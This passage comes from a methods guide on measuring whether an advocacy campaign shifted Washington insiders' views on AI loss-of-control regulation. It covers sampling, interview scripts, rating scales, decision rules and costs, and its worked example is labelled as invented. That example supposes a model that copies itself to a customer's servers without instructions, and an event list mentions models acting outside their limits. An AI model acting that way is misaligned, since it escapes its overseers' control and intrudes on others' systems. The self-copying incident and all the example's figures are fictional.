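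The sample also needs a range of members from each party. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, observe that many different types of Democrat won in November, with little consensus among them. The parties also differ more on some AI questions than on others. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) on five subjects. The party averages were close on four, including safety, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A sample of Democrats who mostly dislike data centres could therefore reveal little about views on loss of control.

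AI companies don't fit the usual division between advocates and decision makers, because their executives lobby and also decide how to test a model and when to release it. On 9 September, for example, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass AI safety legislation. The evaluator should interview company staff as a separate category, leave them out of the main count, and ask what would change their employer's decisions. Lobbyists may not know this, so some interviewees should work on releases or safety testing.

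### Capitals other than Washington

An evaluator working elsewhere has to change the sample and the questions. The European Union already has an AI law, so in Brussels it makes more sense to ask what would justify enforcing it strictly or amending it. In Paris, a few presidential and ministerial advisers may matter more than most of parliament. If only eight people are close to a decision, the evaluator should try to interview all of them and report what they said, without calculating percentages.

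Translation can also merge two codes. German uses the same word, *Sicherheit*, for safety and security, so a coder could easily confuse loss of control with cyberattack. For these reasons, reporting each capital's results separately is better than adding up mentions across countries.

### Short waves and an older baseline

Attention to AI safety can disappear as quickly as it arrives. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* contrasts the UK's "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 with a later summit in the same series, the Paris "AI Action Summit" of early 2025, where the US vice president said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Two waves of interviews three years apart, as in the California preschool study, could miss an entire rise and fall in attention.

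For frontier AI, each wave should last about two weeks and the next should follow within six months. The evaluator should also budget for a small extra wave after a major model release or incident. Without one, it would be hard to tell a brief reaction from a lasting change.

A client may want to know what has changed since before the midterms, but it is too late to interview anyone for that baseline. People interviewed in January 2027 will know who won, what Democrats have promised and what Trump has said since. If asked what they thought about AI in September, some will unintentionally describe what they think now, a problem that documents from September don't have.

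Those documents already show that a campaign starting in 2027 could not claim to have introduced Congress to the issue of loss of control. LaCasse wrote in September that lawmakers in both parties were proposing policies amid growing concern about developers losing control of frontier models. People close to the talks said that one bipartisan bill owed much to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction. However, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that electricity costs were the only issue on which Congress could plausibly act before the election.

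The evaluator can start with press reports but needs a count, such as the number of members of Congress who gave loss of control as a reason for regulation in a hearing, speech or press release in September 2026. The evaluator can then repeat the count each month in 2027. These numbers aren't comparable with percentages from interviews, because they measure what members choose to say in public.

The evaluator should save copies of agency web pages soon, because Trump's order applies to them and may lead staff to rewrite old ones. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker is less useful for this baseline because it mostly records statements from after the election. A single news story can also dominate the tracker. All its entries for 23 November concern the chipmaker Nvidia, which had just reinstated its chief executive.

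### A worked design

Everything in this example is invented. A non-profit plans to brief congressional offices from February to June 2027 on the risk of losing control of AI. Its funder asks whether, between January and July, Washington insiders started citing loss of control, without being prompted, as a reason to regulate frontier AI.

The evaluator interviews 60 bellwethers in the last two weeks of January, after the new Congress has convened, and another 60 from 12 to 23 July, before the summer recess.

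| Category | Unconnected | Connected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior congressional staff | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Executive-branch officials | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Political journalists | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Lobbyists and trade associations | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Former officials and think-tank staff | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| AI company staff | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 60 |

The main count uses only the 40 unconnected people in each wave, of whom 16 are Democrats, 14 are Republicans and 10 have no party role. The July respondents are new but hold similar jobs to the January respondents. For example, if the chief of staff to one Republican on the agriculture committee takes part in January, the chief of staff to another Republican on the committee takes part in July.

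**The script.** The invitation describes a 30-minute conversation about federal policy and promises to name the client at the end.

| Question | Use |
|---|---|
| Which three policy issues are getting the most attention in Washington right now? What is it about each one that concerns people? | Shows AI's overall salience, and gives people a first chance to name a problem |
| Some people favour strict federal rules for the most advanced AI systems and others oppose them. What are the strongest reasons on each side? | The main measure: problems that respondents name as reasons for regulation |
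| Which of these reasons do you find persuasive? | Separates knowing an argument from believing it |
| Which have you heard in a meeting in the last month? | Provides a recent example |
| What has influenced how you think about this? | Identifies possible causes before the interviewer names any |
| How much attention is each of these six problems getting, from 1 to 5? | A prompted comparison, with the problems in random order |
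| How likely is the president to sign a law by the end of 2027 that requires testing of the most capable models before release? | Records expectations as a percentage |
| What did you think this interview was about? Do you have any ties to AI companies or campaigns? | Checks the concealment and the screening |

The question is about strict federal rules rather than *new* ones because Hashim suspects that Congress will pass a tough law in the first few months of 2027. If it did, "new" would mean something different in July.

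**Comparison issues.** The comparison issue within AI is children's safety, because the campaign doesn't work on it. Cyberattacks would be a poor choice, since an incident involving a rogue model could draw attention to both cyberattacks and the campaign's own issue. The question about the top three issues uses drug prices as the comparison from outside AI.

**Policymaker ratings.** Five raters, three of them from outside the campaign, score 30 policymakers in January and July. The evaluator uses the median score for each policymaker. Opposition scores lower than neutrality on the support scale.

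| Score | Support for binding federal rules to keep frontier AI under human control |
|---|---|
| −2 | Works to block them |
| −1 | Opposes them, but does little about it |
| 0 | Has no known position |
| 1 | Has expressed a favourable view |
| 2 | Does something to help beyond voting |
| 3 | Regularly takes the lead |

Newsweek's scale runs from scepticism about AI to enthusiasm for it. A member who is enthusiastic about AI in medicine could still want strict rules for the most capable models, so the evaluator can't use that score to measure support for such rules. The raters score influence from 1 to 4 as before, but they use different criteria for executive officials, such as authority over an agency's decisions.

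**Debriefs and the extra wave.** The evaluator interviews six people from the campaign within two weeks of any of these events:

- A congressional committee schedules, or cancels, a hearing or vote on a bill about loss of control.
- The White House announces a decision on how to test or release frontier models.
- A developer releases a model that it places in its highest risk category.
- A company or government body discloses that a model has acted outside its limits on someone else's systems.

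After a release or incident on this list, the evaluator also interviews an extra wave of 20 unconnected bellwethers, asking only the first five questions. If the event falls during a regular wave, the evaluator instead compares that wave's interviews from before and after the event.

In August, a Delphi panel of 15 people judges why the loss-of-control argument became more or less common. The panel has three members from each of five groups: congressional staff, reporters, lobbyists for unrelated causes, supporters of strict rules, and opponents of strict rules. They rate each possible cause from 1 (no part) to 9 (the main cause), discuss the ratings anonymously, and then rate the causes again. Their evidence file includes the dates of events but not the interview results.

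The evaluator writes the decision rule before the first interview and gives the funder a copy. Each conclusion has its own test, so favorable results from one method cannot make up for missing evidence from another.

| Permitted conclusion | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Insiders volunteer loss of control more often | At least 8 more of the 40 name it in July; the 95% interval excludes zero; the rise beats that for children's safety by at least 4 people; mentions increase in both parties |
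| Influential policymakers became more supportive | The influence-weighted mean rises by at least 0.25, using January's influence scores, and raters can give a dated act for each increase |
| The campaign contributed to the general shift | Public statements rose after the campaign began and before any other likely cause; at least a quarter of those who name loss of control in July credit the campaign or repeat its distinctive message; the panel's median for the campaign is at least 6, without disagreement |
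| The campaign influenced a particular office | A dated document, or the office's own account, supports what advocates said in the debrief |

If the evidence falls short, the report will state only that the evaluation did not establish the conclusion.

### When the methods disagree

On 10 May, a company discloses that one of its models copied itself to a customer's servers without instructions. The extra wave follows in late May, and 11 of the 20 respondents name loss of control. Here are the other results:

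| Measure | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected bellwethers naming AI in their top three | 34 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Naming drug prices in their top three | 9 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Giving loss of control as a reason for rules | 8 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Giving cyberattacks | 14 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Giving children's safety | 19 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Influence-weighted support | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Counting only mentions of AI would have shown almost no change, but mentions of loss of control rose from 20 to 45 percent, an increase of 25 percentage points with an interval of about 5 to 45 points. That increase of 10 people is much larger than the increase of 1 for children's safety. Mentions rose from 4 to 9 among the 16 Democrats, from 2 to 4 among the 14 Republicans and from 2 to 5 among the rest. The result passes every part of the test, although two additional Republicans are weak evidence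 of a shift in their party.

The ratings suggest that this change had little effect on the most powerful people. Five junior members each became one point more supportive, but two committee chairs became less supportive, and their influence almost cancelled out the gains. People can hear an argument more often, and even repeat it, while the chairs who control a bill turn against it.

The methods also disagree about the cause. In the debriefs, the campaign's staff attribute the shift to their briefings, which reached 70 offices. The monthly count of public statements points elsewhere:

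| | Sept 2026 | Jan 2027 | Feb | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress citing loss of control | 24 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 34 | 29 |

This count did not visibly change during three months of briefings, then jumped in the month of the incident. Of the 18 bellwethers who named loss of control in July, 12 mentioned the incident when asked what had influenced them. Only 4 credited the campaign or repeated its comparison with a bridge opened before anyone has tested it. That is 22 percent, just short of the required 25 percent.

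The Delphi panel gives the incident a median score of 8, without disagreement. The campaign's median is 5, but its middle scores run from 3 to 7, which counts as disagreement under RAND's test.

Campaign staff said in a debrief that a senator's office had adopted their argument in March, and the office provides a memo from 22 March that cites the briefing. This claim does meet the rule, so the evaluator can report that the campaign influenced that office.

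The evaluator may therefore conclude:

> Between January and July 2027, unconnected Washington insiders became more likely to volunteer loss of control as a reason for regulating frontier AI. The incident in May was probably the main cause. The campaign influenced at least one Senate office, but the evaluation did not establish that it contributed to the wider shift. Support among influential policymakers did not measurably increase.

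The report to the funder should also mention the September 2026 count. Twice as many members cited loss of control then as in January, so some of the rise after January may be a recovery from an unusually quiet month. Election campaigning could have inflated the September figure, and the membership of Congress has changed since. Still, it would be misleading to tell the funder that insiders discovered the problem in 2027.

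Calling the campaign a failure would be just as misleading. Its briefings may have prepared some offices to see the incident as a loss of control instead of an ordinary cyberattack. The evaluator could test this by comparing how briefed and unbriefed offices described the incident in their first public statements. The campaign chose whom to brief, though, so those offices may have been more receptive from the start. A future campaign could make this comparison much stronger by listing suitable offices and choosing at random which to brief first.

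Other conflicts need different checks. If support ratings had risen while the bellwethers' answers stayed the same, the campaign might have persuaded its targets without reaching anyone else, or the raters might have become more generous. Checking the dated acts behind each score would help show which had happened. If only public statements had increased, members might have been responding to voters on a subject they spent little time on in private, and the question about recent meetings would be a better guide than the statements.

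### What it costs and what to cut

These estimates assume that each full interview takes an hour to arrange, half an hour to conduct and an hour to write up. They also assume three debriefs and one extra wave.

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two main waves | 120 interviews × 2.5 | 300 |
| Extra wave | 20 interviews × 1.75 | 35 |
| Debriefs | 18 interviews × 2 | 36 |
| **Interviewers' total** | | **371** |
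| Coding by two people | 140 interviews × 2 × 0.5 | 140 |
| Policymaker ratings | 5 raters × 2 waves × 3 | 30 |
| Counting public statements | | 40 |
| Running the Delphi panel | | 60 |
| **Overall total** | | **641** |

Each main wave takes 150 hours, so two full-time interviewers could finish one in just under two weeks. They should start arranging interviews several weeks before it begins, because senior staff often cancel. Both should interview a similar mix of people in each wave, in case one of them is better at drawing out detailed answers.

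A small organisation should drop the Delphi panel first. This saves 60 hours and $4,500, at the $300 per person that RAND paid in its opioid study. In the example, the panel mostly confirmed what the dates and the bellwethers had already suggested about the incident, and it couldn't agree about the campaign.

The organisation should next cut the interviews with the 20 connected bellwethers in each wave, which saves 100 hours of interviewing and 40 of coding. These bellwethers don't contribute to the main count, and the campaign probably talks to many of them anyway. After that, the organisation could rate only the ten or so policymakers who can block a bill.

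An organisation that can't afford 80 interviews with unconnected bellwethers should not halve the number. With 20 per wave, the same rise from 20 to 45 percent would have an interval of about −3 to 53 points and would fail the test. The organisation would do better to stop measuring what insiders volunteer. It could instead count public statements and hold the debriefs, which would take about 76 hours in total. This would show whether lawmakers cite loss of control more often in public and which offices can trace that to the campaign.
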